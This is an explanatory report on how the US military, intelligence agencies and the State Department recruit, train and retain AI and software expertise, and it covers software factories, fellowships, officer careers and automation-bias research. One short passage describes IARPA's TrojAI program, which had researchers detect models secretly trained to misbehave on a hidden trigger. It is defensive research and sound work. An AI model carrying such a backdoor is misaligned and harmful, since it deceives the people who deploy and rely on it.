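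The mixed teams were hard to sustain. Bryon Kroger, a founder, said airmen usually came for six months, so half the staff changed every half year. Airmen who came for three years often went on to jobs unrelated to software. Commanders and their top staff also rotated every two years. Budget pressure reduced pay for contractors, and a former commander said cuts to training had pulled the unit away from its methods. Some senior officers disliked a culture in which a junior airman could challenge a colonel's idea.

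In 2025 Kessel Run's commander, Colonel Richard Lopez, began moving the coding to companies. Each group of products would be the responsibility of one company, and government engineers would oversee the work. Lopez said that his staff would still work with the companies every day and that the Air Force would own the code. A senior engineer at Kessel Run objected that the military had bought software this way for decades, with poor results.

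Kroger supported the change because training an experienced programmer takes years and the Air Force needs good software now. He runs a company that develops military software, so he may benefit from it. But he also wanted airmen to keep working beside contractors for six months and then move into purchasing, where they could write better contracts and push back on a company's design. The engineer was less hopeful and said very few people know how to write Kessel Run's methods into a government contract.

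Kessel Run was still operating in June 2026, when the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center said it was using AI to deliver software faster. AI coding tools could reduce the number of programmers a software factory needs, but someone still has to decide what the software should do and check that it works.

### The Army Software Factory

The Army put its software factory at a community college in Austin, Texas. The first 25 soldiers arrived in January 2021 for a three-year posting that included a six-month course followed by practical work. The plan was to have 180 people on site, according to Community Impact's *From a rifle to a keyboard* (2021). Soldiers of any rank and specialty can apply. One of its software engineers had operated an artillery radar and had little technical experience before she joined. She has since worked on targeting software that addresses problems she had faced.

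The factory's products include a tool that shows commanders how much ammunition, water and working equipment their units have. *Infantry officer finds new mission at Army Software Factory* (Fath, 2026) reports that several divisions use it instead of radio calls and spreadsheets. The article comes from the Army's own public affairs staff and includes no usage or error figures. But the tool's spread to several divisions is a good sign, because busy units tend to drop software that wastes their time.

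The factory has been unusually stable. Colonel Vito Errico, who helped start it as a major, was still its director in January 2026, when the Army signed a 10-year agreement with Austin Community College. The agreement is worth $16 million, according to the college's *ACC, U.S. Army Deepen Landmark Partnership to Redefine Military Technical Training* (2026), or an average of $1.6 million a year. Soldiers' pay is separate, so the program's total cost is higher.

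Soldiers take different paths after the factory. Lieutenant Colonel Kenton Satterwhite, an infantry officer who led six software teams, was due to leave in summer 2026 to command a cavalry battalion. First Lieutenant Johnathan Riemerspeters said he had moved from air defense to the Army's new software career field (Fath 2026, *Army & ACC*). With Satterwhite's move, the Army loses a software manager but gains a battalion commander who understands software. It is unclear how many soldiers have followed each path.

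### Fewer and larger software organizations

The services created software factories faster than they could organize them. By August 2022 the Air Force had 17, along with three software engineering groups, and was considering a reorganization, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF software factories*. Separate factories can solve local problems quickly, but each needs its own senior engineers, security approvals and users. Two factories may also build nearly the same tool.

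In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth gave the services 90 days to present plans for reducing overlap among their laboratories, software factories and similar units. It is unclear how many factories have merged or closed as a result. The Marine Corps started its factory in March 2023 as a pilot planned to end in March 2026, and the factory's future is also uncertain.

The Army is asking its separate software center to earn more of its budget. Army offices can pay the center, hire a company, or use both. Customers already provide about a fifth of the center's funding, just under $23 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Charging customers discourages projects that nobody wants, but it also requires offices with little technical knowledge to decide whether the center or a company would do the better job.

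### The Defense Digital Service

The Defense Digital Service, founded in 2015, brought engineers from technology companies into the Pentagon for short tours. In 2016 it started Hack the Pentagon, which paid outside hackers to report flaws in the department's public websites. The team worked on urgent problems for the department's leaders, who could help when another office refused to cooperate. The merger that created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) put a layer of management between the team and the deputy secretary.

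*Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as Entire Staff Resigns* (SOFX, April 2025) reported that the team would close by May 1. Politico attributed the resignations to pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting program. People on short tours usually come for a particular mission and can easily find other work, so an organization that depends on them can close in a few weeks.

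### Tech Force and War Force

Eight months later, OPM began recruiting for the US Tech Force. It planned to hire about 1,000 people a year, mostly early in their careers, to work for one or two years at agencies including the Defense and State departments. Pay was expected to range from $150,000 to $200,000, according to Fortune (2025). About 30 companies, including OpenAI, Palantir and xAI, agreed to help with training, mentoring or recruitment, and some will send experienced managers to lead teams.

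The program is large compared with earlier ones but small compared with the government's staff losses in 2025. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the Biden administration's AI hiring campaign brought in about 250 people in a year and that the US Digital Corps, a similar fellowship, had 70 in its 2024 class.

OPM recruits and assesses applicants for Tech Force, but each agency has to hire them and pay them from its own budget. A similar arrangement worked poorly in the Presidential Management Fellows program, which the government ended in 2025. Over the program's last 10 years, on average, half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring probably led some candidates to take other jobs. LawAI suggests that Congress fund Tech Force directly and that OPM match candidates with agencies,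 much as new doctors are matched with hospitals.

Managers on loan bring current industry experience but also conflicts of interest. They must take unpaid leave or resign from their companies, though Tech Force expects them to be able to keep their unvested shares. Ethics offices may have to decide case by case which projects each manager can work on.

The Pentagon launched its own version, War Force, on June 30, 2026. The engineers will work inside military units, where they can watch people use what they build. Appointments last two years and can extend to four, and pay ranges from $125,776 to $197,200, according to MeriTalk. Applications closed after 10 days. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* described a campaign to attract hundreds of applicants, so the program may hire far fewer.

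Even several hundred hires would replace only a small share of the technical staff the department lost. About 7,600 of its information technology employees left by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*. The new engineers may be more useful for AI work than many who left, but they will have less time in the job. At average vetting times, an engineer who starts on a preliminary determination will spend about four months of a two-year appointment without full access to classified systems.

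Both programs focus on deploying AI. Tech Force's listed projects include AI implementation, application development and data modernization, but LawAI points out that they do not include evaluation. An engineer who spends two years connecting a model to an agency's files will learn a lot about how it fails. But if nobody asks her to measure those failures, her experience will do little to help the official who has to approve the next model.

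### Fellowships with outside funding

Outside organizations pay some fellows to work in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies since the 1970s, with scientific societies paying for many of the congressional fellows. TechCongress, which relies on foundation funding, places technologists in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with knowledge of AI and other new technologies in agencies, Congress and think tanks. NobleReach, the nonprofit that recruits young technologists, was set up after the 2022 sale of LMI, a government consulting firm.

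Critics of this kind of fellowship argue that a donor can influence policy by choosing which experts an office can get for free. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows in Senate offices and at agencies including the Defense Department. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, had earlier given OpenAI $30 million, and one of its leaders was married to Anthropic's president. Critics feared that the fellows would help the leading AI companies by steering officials' attention from present harms to hypothetical catastrophes. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or choose fellows for their views on AI risk.

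These connections are a good reason to disclose who pays each fellow, but they don't show that any fellow gave biased advice. An office with no technical staff is the most likely to need a free expert and the least able to notice bias in the expert's recommendations. It can protect itself by taking fellows from programs with different donors and asking the fellow to explain the best case against a recommendation.

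### When people leave with what they learned

Short-term service is expensive to maintain. An agency that needs 100 engineers and keeps each for two years must recruit 50 a year, compared with about 12 if they stay for eight. Each new engineer needs a clearance and time to learn how the agency works, and the software that departing engineers leave behind still needs maintenance. *Pentagon Campaign Seeks Engineers for Defense AI and Software Modernization* raises the concern that War Force engineers may build tools their units cannot repair.

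Supporters reply that people are supposed to move on. Hegseth argues in his memo that some jobs benefit from a steady rotation of military operators and private-sector technologists. Arun Gupta of NobleReach wants public service to be one part of a career that also includes industry. The argument is particularly strong for frontier AI, because someone who left a leading company five years ago has missed most of what matters about current models. Former fellows may also return in more senior jobs or help their companies understand the government.

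Some evidence also suggests that short-term help can produce results. The US Digital Service, whose technologists serve for limited terms, worked with Medicare and Medicaid officials to help four states renew people's health coverage. The states' share of automatic renewals rose by an estimated 21.6 percentage points relative to other states, according to a study that MeriTalk describes. But this was a well-defined problem in a civilian program, and the states had permanent staff to run the system afterward, whereas evaluating frontier models is a continuing job.

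Rotation therefore works best when the agency has permanent staff who can take over the work. LawAI proposes letting fellows who finish Tech Force move into ordinary federal jobs without competing against the public, as former Peace Corps volunteers can. It also suggests sending some federal employees to technology companies for a year or two. DIU already does something similar inside the government through its Immersive Commercial Acquisition Program, which gives the department's purchasing staff experience with DIU's methods to take back to their own offices. The program teaches them to buy technology quickly, but they would still need separate training in how to test it.

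## AI training and technical careers in the armed forces

Engineers on two-year appointments take most of what they learn with them when they leave. An officer may serve for 20 years or more, so the armed forces can benefit for longer from training their own people. Everyone who uses AI or acts on its output needs basic literacy, and people who run a particular system need operator training. The much smaller group whose main job is building, testing and maintaining AI needs specialist training.

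### Basic literacy

Basic AI literacy means knowing roughly how a model works, how it fails and when not to use it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members will decide when to use AI systems, so they have to recognize when handing a decision to a machine would be wrong. He also thinks the staff shortage in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division could make this harder to teach across the force.

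The Pentagon offered free training sessions when it opened GenAI.mil in December 2025. Early users still had many questions about how to use the portal in their daily work, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). It is unclear how many of its roughly 2 million weekly users have taken a course, or whether anyone tested what they learned.

West Point, the Army's academy for future officers, has more time to teach AI. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), all cadets learn to work with AI tools whatever their major, and they move from basic concepts to applied work. But the academy produces only a minority of new Army officers, and enlisted soldiers train elsewhere.

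Testing AI literacy with a questionnaire can be misleading. In an experiment described in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who acted out the training of a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They gained most in their understanding of data, but did not score significantly higher on recognizing when AI is trying to persuade them or how it might influence them. Those skills matter more to an officer reading a confidently worded summary.

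### Operator training

The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which teaches mid-career officers, added a 48-hour elective called AI Basics in the 2025–26 academic year. According to DVIDS's *Beyond the basic rifleman*, an article by the college's public affairs staff, 130 students took it, and nearly two thirds had little or no experience using AI in operations. They included chaplains, medical officers and military police.

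The course first covers how developers build and train language models and how a model breaks text into tokens, the small pieces it processes. Students then build an agent for a problem in their next unit. A Zambian officer, Lieutenant Colonel Victor Simukonda, built one to help soldiers understand military doctrine. Every student finished an agent before graduating, so instructors could check whether students could build one that ran. DVIDS reports no error rates, so it is unclear how often an agent like Simukonda's misstates doctrine.

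The training lasts only 48 hours, or six working days, but the college expects nearly three times as many students to leave with AI skills next year and is moving some of the first lessons into the core curriculum. The instructors also expect graduates to teach their subordinates, which is an efficient way to spread skills but would spread any bad habits too.

The Pentagon plans to train far more people in AI by including its cybersecurity staff. On November 17, 2026, Mark Gorak, who directs cyber academic engagement for the chief information officer, announced that AI will be "a fundamental requirement" in training for every cybersecurity role. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that the department has 79 such roles and is short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. The length, content and starting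 date of the AI training are still unclear.

Gorak also wants to hire cyber staff based on a test rather than a résumé. Candidates would work under a time limit on a cyber range, an isolated network for practicing attacks and defenses, and could use AI. This is a much better check than a course certificate. But a strict time limit could reward candidates who accept whatever the AI suggests, unless the testers plant some wrong suggestions and record who catches them.

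### A technical officer's career

Military careers make it hard for an officer to stay a specialist. Under a 1980 law, officers compete for promotion at fairly fixed points, and those passed over twice usually have to leave or retire. Promotion boards rely heavily on commanders' evaluations and, in most branches, look for success in command and in demanding staff jobs.

Suppose a new Army officer has a computer science degree and wants to work on AI. A fairly successful career might go like this.

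| Years of service | Rank and job | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Lieutenant: branch training, platoon leader, junior staff job | Uses the same tools as everyone else |
| 4–8 | Captain: further schooling, then command of a company | Very little |
| 8–10 | Captain: master's degree in machine learning, paid for by the Army | Full-time study |
| 10–11 | Major: 10-month staff course | Perhaps an elective |
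| 11–14 | Major: operations officer or second in command of a battalion | Very little |
| 14–16 | Major: job in an AI office | Full time |
| 16–18 | Lieutenant colonel: command of a battalion | Approves other people's use of it |

She spends four of these 18 years on AI, two of them as a student. By the time she gets an AI job, she has been away from the subject for four years. An officer who finished a master's degree in mid-2022 and returned to AI in 2026 would have been away from the field since before ChatGPT was released.

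The staff course is one example of how the career system draws officers away from technical work. The Army considers officers for the 10-month version only if it has selected them for major, and the rest study by distance learning, according to personnel messages reposted on Army National Guard AGR Jobs (2026). A place on the full course is therefore a mark of success, and an ambitious specialist would hesitate to refuse it. If she also skipped the battalion job to stay in an AI office, the promotion board might pass her over for lieutenant colonel, and she would probably retire as a major.

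Rotation helps future generals understand more than one part of the Army and gives wartime units officers who can replace one another. A battalion commander who has worked with software, like the one who left the Army Software Factory in 2026, may also make better decisions about AI. Congress loosened the rules on officer careers in 2018, for example by letting officers ask to skip a promotion board while they finish a degree or an important assignment. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open question whether military personnel systems can adapt to AI.

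### AI officers and warrant officers

The Army's main remedy for officers is a separate career field for AI and machine learning, the 49B specialty, which it created on October 31, 2025. Officers with a few years of service could apply from January 5 to February 6, 2026, and the Army planned to move those it selected into the field by October 1. They should finish the transition in 2027. The Army did not announce how many officers it wanted, and it is unclear how many it chose.

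The new officers will get graduate-level training and practice in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*. The field could also help the Army use the technical degrees it pays for, such as those from Carnegie Mellon University, because a 49B code gives personnel officers a simple way to find the graduates and a reason to keep them in technical work. Whether talented officers stay will depend on how many of them the Army promotes, and the first promotion results are probably years away.

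Warrant officers, who rank between enlisted members and commissioned officers, are another model for technical careers. They normally stay in one technical specialty for most of their careers, so they can be promoted for expertise without commanding large units. The Army is considering warrant officers for the AI field. In 2025 it also created a robotics technician specialty to give brigades and special forces groups an expert who can train others in robotics and AI.

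The Air Force stopped appointing warrant officers in 1959 but brought them back in 2024 for cyber and information technology. Cohen (2024) reported in *Air Force eyes picking first cyber warrant officer cohort this summer* that warrant officers could bridge gaps between narrow specialties, such as defensive cyber operations and communications for deployed forces. The service selected 78 people for the first group from those already working in these fields, so it kept existing experts longer rather than adding new ones.

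### Direct commissions

The Army can make a civilian an officer without the usual years of preparation. It has long done this for doctors, lawyers and chaplains, and it now wants to do the same for engineers with three to five years of experience in areas such as AI, robotics and networks. They would enter as lieutenants or captains and mostly serve in operational units.

Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reports that fewer than 50 officers a year typically enter this way. Officials said the program could grow significantly, and boards will now consider candidates every three months. Recruits learn basics such as marksmanship and land navigation in a short course, then take the normal training for their specialty.

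The process used to take about 18 months, and many candidates gave up. The Army says it has cut this to about six months by putting its recruiting command in charge of screening and waivers. But an engineer who joins as a captain still enters the promotion system described above, and would be due for a staff course and a battalion job within several years.

### Detachment 201

On June 13, 2025, the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. On June 10, 2026, three more joined: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan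 Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group.

Members of the detachment must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*). If all seven served only the minimum, the Army would get 784 hours a year, which is less than five months of full-time work by one person. The detachment can therefore offer advice but can't do much of the testing or purchasing work that agencies lack staff for.

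The Army credits the first four tech executives commissioned into Detachment 201 with influencing its work on munitions supply chains, investment in its arsenals and depots, autonomous systems, and defenses against drones. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) describes an interview in which Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said the four helped plan how to place software developers in operational units and apply self-driving car technology to aerial and maritime robots. No independent assessment of these claims is available.

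Critics object to the tech executives' rank and to their conflicts of interest. Officers usually need 15 to 20 years to become lieutenant colonels, according to El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026), while the executives trained for about four weeks. Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq veteran, argued that this devalued the commitment of career officers. The practical argument for the high rank is that commanders pay attention to it. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) notes that lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank that gets an officer into a Pentagon meeting.

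The conflict of interest is more serious because the executives kept their jobs. Palantir depends heavily on Pentagon contracts, and OpenAI won a $200 million defense contract within days of the ceremony. Nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides told Military.com that they strongly supported bringing technologists into uniform, but almost all criticized how the Army had introduced the program, and several warned that future deals with these companies would look like favoritism. On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk. It is unclear whether the inspector general did so.

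Army spokesman Steve Warren replied in June 2025 that the executives were "not making acquisition decisions" and that the Army wanted competition. But Army lawyers still had to work out what counted as a conflict of interest, and the new officers had no assignments, according to Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025). By June 2026, a spokesman had told DefenseScoop that members must stay out of any matter that affects their finances, file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars members from choosing vendors.

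These rules deal well with the most obvious danger, an executive who helps his own company win a contract. They work less well for general advice, because a strategy for autonomous systems can increase demand for a company's products long before anyone asks for bids. The disclosures are confidential, so outsiders can't check how the Army applies the rules. Strict recusal also keeps the Army from using Sankar on the subject he knows best. Miller said Sankar can't work on any AI program as a reservist and has helped with talent management instead.

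### Does training reduce over-trust?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it, and it can affect skilled people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

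| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even experts got more than half the cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Another simulation found that more senior radiology trainees had 91 percent lower odds of automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* notes that this estimate comes from only 20 trainees, who read written cases rather than images. Both studies concern medical knowledge, so the closest military equivalent is experience in identifying targets, not a course on AI.

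The best military evidence comes from West Point. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets to identify military targets, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. The cadets' judgment was less distorted than the public's, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what its accuracy justified.

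This is encouraging, but the experiment did not test a training course. West Point selects its students, and they may differ from the public in many other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they earned a little course credit for it. The public also answered earlier, when people had less experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference.

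In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that training people about automation bias made them less likely to act on wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to failures of the automated aid during training. Those participants checked its advice more carefully afterward, although some still followed wrong advice. Both experiments used much simpler systems than a language model, but they suggest that courses should warn students about errors and also give them realistic ones to find.

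Training can't make up for an AI tool that discourages users from checking its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data using AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and those who viewed AI more favorably also corrected fewer. A course that mainly makes officers enthusiastic about AI could therefore make them more likely to over-trust it.

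Teaching people to distrust every system would be dangerous too. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress. A good test of operator training would therefore mix correct and incorrect advice, and count how often students accept incorrect advice and how often they reject correct advice.

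## Technical staff in intelligence agencies and foreign ministries

The armed forces train people to use AI in the field, while intelligence agencies and foreign ministries tell their governments what other countries' AI can do and negotiate over it. Outsiders know much less about the experts in these agencies than about those in the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies keep most staffing figures secret, and foreign ministries usually move diplomats to new jobs every few years.

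### Where intelligence agencies keep their AI specialists

AI specialists work in several parts of the US intelligence system, and only some of them study foreign countries.

| Organization | What its technical staff do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CIA Directorate of Mission Systems | Run the agency's data, networks and cybersecurity | Tools for officers |
| CIA science, technology and weapons analysts | Judge foreign weapons and technology | Assessing other countries |
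| AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Study how attackers could steal or manipulate AI systems, and recommend defenses | Protecting American AI |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' intelligence centers | Analyze foreign weapons, some of which use AI | Assessing other countries |
| Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Fund and manage research by universities and companies | New methods |
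| In-Q-Tel | Invest in start-ups whose products the agencies could use | Tools for officers |

The CIA created a Directorate of Digital Innovation in 2015, and Director John Ratcliffe turned it into the Directorate of Mission Systems in mid-2026, according to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*. The new directorate concentrates on cybersecurity, data and computing infrastructure. It gave up offensive hacking and open-source intelligence (the study of public material such as foreign news and research papers). Chinese companies publish many of their models and papers, and the engineers who build the CIA's tools may now work further from the colleagues who study them.

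Ratcliffe also said that new purchasing rules had let the CIA make nearly 400 acquisitions of commercial technology within months, which would once have taken several years. He was promoting his own reform, and the number doesn't show whether the products worked. If the CIA tests what it buys, it also needs more testers when it buys faster.

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023. It also has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing unreleased models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The AI Security Center's future is uncertain because General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, began a reorganization in September 2026 that creates five "mission centers", including one for AI. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it is unclear what will happen to the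 Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the AI Security Center began.

The NSA's new centers are supposed to be fully working by January 2027. A reorganization about a decade ago tried to combine the agency's offensive and defensive staff, and many current and former officials consider it a failure. The agency abandoned another plan it had started around the beginning of Trump's second term. A new AI center could bring scattered specialists together, but engineers may be unsure whom they report to for much of the first year.

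IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. Its program managers usually serve for a few years and pay outside teams to solve a defined problem. Researchers in its TrojAI program, for example, received sets of AI models and had to identify the ones secretly trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. The Pentagon would need the same skill to find the kind of poisoned model that Emil Michael feared. But even when a research program succeeds, an agency still needs people who can apply the method to a model it is about to buy.

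The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 as an independent nonprofit that invests in young technology companies. It can pay its staff outside the civil service scale, and it looks for products that are useful in intelligence and also have commercial customers. It was an early investor in Palantir. A review that Congress ordered in 2001 judged the idea sound but warned that the CIA had trouble putting the products to use. Cohen and Levinthal's research on absorptive capacity would predict this difficulty. In-Q-Tel's closeness to industry also creates conflicts of interest. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that nearly half of its trustees had a financial connection to a company it had funded.

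### How a technical judgment reaches the president

If the CIA hears that a Chinese laboratory has trained a very capable model on far fewer chips than American companies use, the claim passes through several people before a president reads it.

1. **Collection.** An officer's source, an intercepted message or a published paper supplies the claim. The report describes how reliable the source has been but usually hides the person's identity.
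2. **Analysis.** A science and technology analyst compares the claim with what is known about the laboratory's chips, staff and earlier models. If the laboratory has published the model, she can ask government testers to run it.
3. **Drafting.** She writes a judgment, says how likely it is and how confident she is, and describes the evidence.
4. **Review.** Managers and editors question the argument and usually shorten it.
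5. **Coordination.** Analysts elsewhere in the CIA and in other agencies comment, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent.
6. **Delivery.** The judgment appears in the president's daily briefing or in a longer assessment, and an official may explain it in person.

Technical detail can disappear at several of these steps. If five people edit the text in turn and each has a one in 10 chance of deleting an important qualification, the qualification has a 59 percent chance of reaching the reader. For example, if the analyst wrote that the laboratory had counted only its final training run, an editor who doesn't know why that matters may cut it to save space. The president would then read something close to the mistaken headline about DeepSeek in January 2025.

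The agencies changed their rules after the Iraq error, and since 2007 common standards have required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. These rules would have made it harder to hide how little the rocket analysts knew about the aluminum tubes. But they govern how analysts reason and write, so an analyst without technical knowledge could follow them all and still give the president a poor estimate.

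The fifth step depends partly on the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which is much smaller than it was. In August 2025 its director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a staff cut of more than 40 percent. Further cuts in June 2026 reached what *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes as a central part of the office's coordinating work. The office placed a senior official on leave and is thought to have returned borrowed staff to their own agencies. Supporters of the cuts consider the office an extra layer of bureaucracy, and fewer layers could mean fewer editors. But the office is the obvious place to bring together the government's few AI specialists when agencies disagree, as they did over the Iraqi tubes.

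In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, to also lead the government-wide Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he will depend on others for technical advice.

### Building tools and assessing foreign AI

Most of the AI work that intelligence agencies describe publicly helps their own staff work faster. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes "AI coworkers" for CIA analysts and tools that help the NSA decide which intercepted material to examine first. Engineers who build these tools need to know about databases, security and how a model handles long documents.

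Assessing another country's AI requires some of the same knowledge and much more. The analyst in the example above would need to understand how companies train models, follow Chinese research and know which chips a laboratory could plausibly obtain. She would also have to judge secret sources, which the nuclear scientists who misjudged the Soviet bomb found difficult. An engineer who connects a model to the CIA's archives gets little practice in these skills.

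Far fewer staff almost certainly assess foreign AI than build tools for analysts, because every analyst can use a tool but only a few offices follow foreign AI closely. No agency publishes a figure for either group. The best public work on Chinese models comes from CAISI, which is outside the intelligence agencies, but those agencies may write equally good assessments and keep them secret.

An engineer who has tried to run a large model on too few chips knows which shortcuts reduce accuracy, and could tell an analyst whether a Chinese claim about such work is plausible. Secrecy rules make this harder than it would be in a company, since the engineer may not be allowed to see the report that prompted the question. An agency can solve much of the problem by clearing a few engineers for the relevant material and making consultation part of their job.

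### Recruits and cuts

The published numbers describe whole agencies and rarely say anything about AI.

The CIA does not disclose how many people it employs, but a budget that Edward Snowden leaked to The Washington Post in 2013 put the number at 21,575. In May 2025 the Post reported that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA positions over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. That would be 5 to 6 percent of the workforce if the CIA is still about its 2013 size. The NSA probably employs more than 30,000 civilians and service members, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), a Spanish version of a Washington Post article. Press reports in 2025 said the agency aimed to cut up to 2,000 civilians.

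Nobody outside the agencies can say how many AI specialists left. One anonymous former official told the Post that the NSA was "begging" people to come back, especially leaders, though former officials often dislike a reorganization. The account is consistent with Rudd's decision to consider outsiders for the five new jobs, which also unsettled people close to the agency. An outsider from a technology company could know far more about frontier models than anyone the NSA could promote, but would have to learn how intelligence works during the reorganization.

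The CIA is recruiting while its workforce shrinks. It had a wave of retirements in 2025. In 2026, deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency was hiring its largest class of operations officers in 20 years and was on course to meet all its hiring targets for the fiscal year, according to Aaj Tak's *CIA कर रही है 20 साल की सबसे बड़ी भर्ती*. Ellis wants more officers with scientific and technical backgrounds, though he does not require a science degree, and he expects the workforce to be considerably more technical in five years.

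These recruits will mostly persuade foreigners to share secrets. China is a major reason for the expansion, because the CIA is trying to learn more about Chinese AI, advanced chip and biotechnology companies. Ellis said that information about semiconductors is found in different places from political or military secrets, so the agency needs different people to collect it. A technically trained officer can ask a Chinese engineer better questions and notice when the answers make no sense. But if the CIA collects more documents about chip factories without hiring more people who can interpret them, analysts won't understand the additional material.

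### What secrecy hides

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep staffing details secret. A foreign government that knew the CIA had four analysts working on Chinese AI chips could try to identify and recruit one of them, and a list of job openings would show which subjects the agency knows least about.

The same secrecy prevents outsiders from measuring the expertise gap. The government publishes the total intelligence budget without breaking it down by agency or subject. Most civilian agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but intelligence agencies do not have to. Audits have shown how many of the Pentagon's AI oversight posts were empty, but no comparable audit of the CIA is public. The congressional intelligence committees can ask for the figures in private, though their own small staffs must then judge whether, say, 30 analysts would be enough.

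Secrecy also affects who applies. An AI researcher's reputation depends partly on published work, and most of her work for the CIA would never appear under her name. Some experts are attracted anyway because they would see evidence that nobody in a company or university can.

### Why diplomats move on

Foreign ministries keep few secrets about their technical staff, and the State Department publishes much more about its own than intelligence agencies do. The department has trouble keeping these staff in technical work because its career system favors generalists.

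Diplomats in the US Foreign Service usually spend two to four years in a posting. An officer sent to the embassy in Tokyo to work on export controls for chip-making equipment might spend her first year learning what the machines do and which officials at the Japanese trade ministry make decisions, become useful in her second, and apply for her next job in her third. That job may be unrelated, such as supervising visas in Nairobi, and her replacement in Tokyo may never have worked on export controls.

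Foreign ministries have good reasons to rotate their officers. An officer who spends 10 years in one country may begin to see things as its government does, dangerous posts have to be filled, and ambassadors need broad experience. But an officer who insisted on working only on AI would miss the management jobs and varied postings that promotion panels value, much like the Army major who stays too long in an AI office.

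Much technology diplomacy depends on ordinary diplomatic skill. Nathaniel Fick, who became the first US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy in 2022, told the Defense Writers Group (2023) that his first diplomatic trip was to Bucharest, to gather votes for the election of the International Telecommunication Union's secretary-general. The American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian by a wide margin. She needed people who could persuade governments, and knowledge of radio engineering would have won her few votes. Negotiating a treaty that defines which AI models it covers would take both diplomatic and technical skill.

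### The State Department's digital bureau

The State Department first gave cyber issues their own office in 2011. In April 2022 it created the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which reported to the deputy secretary. GAO had criticized an earlier plan for such a bureau because the department had not consulted other agencies or shown what data supported it, and the department fixed both problems. In January 2023 the department added a separate office for the special envoy for critical and emerging technology, which worked on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology and reported directly to the secretary of state.

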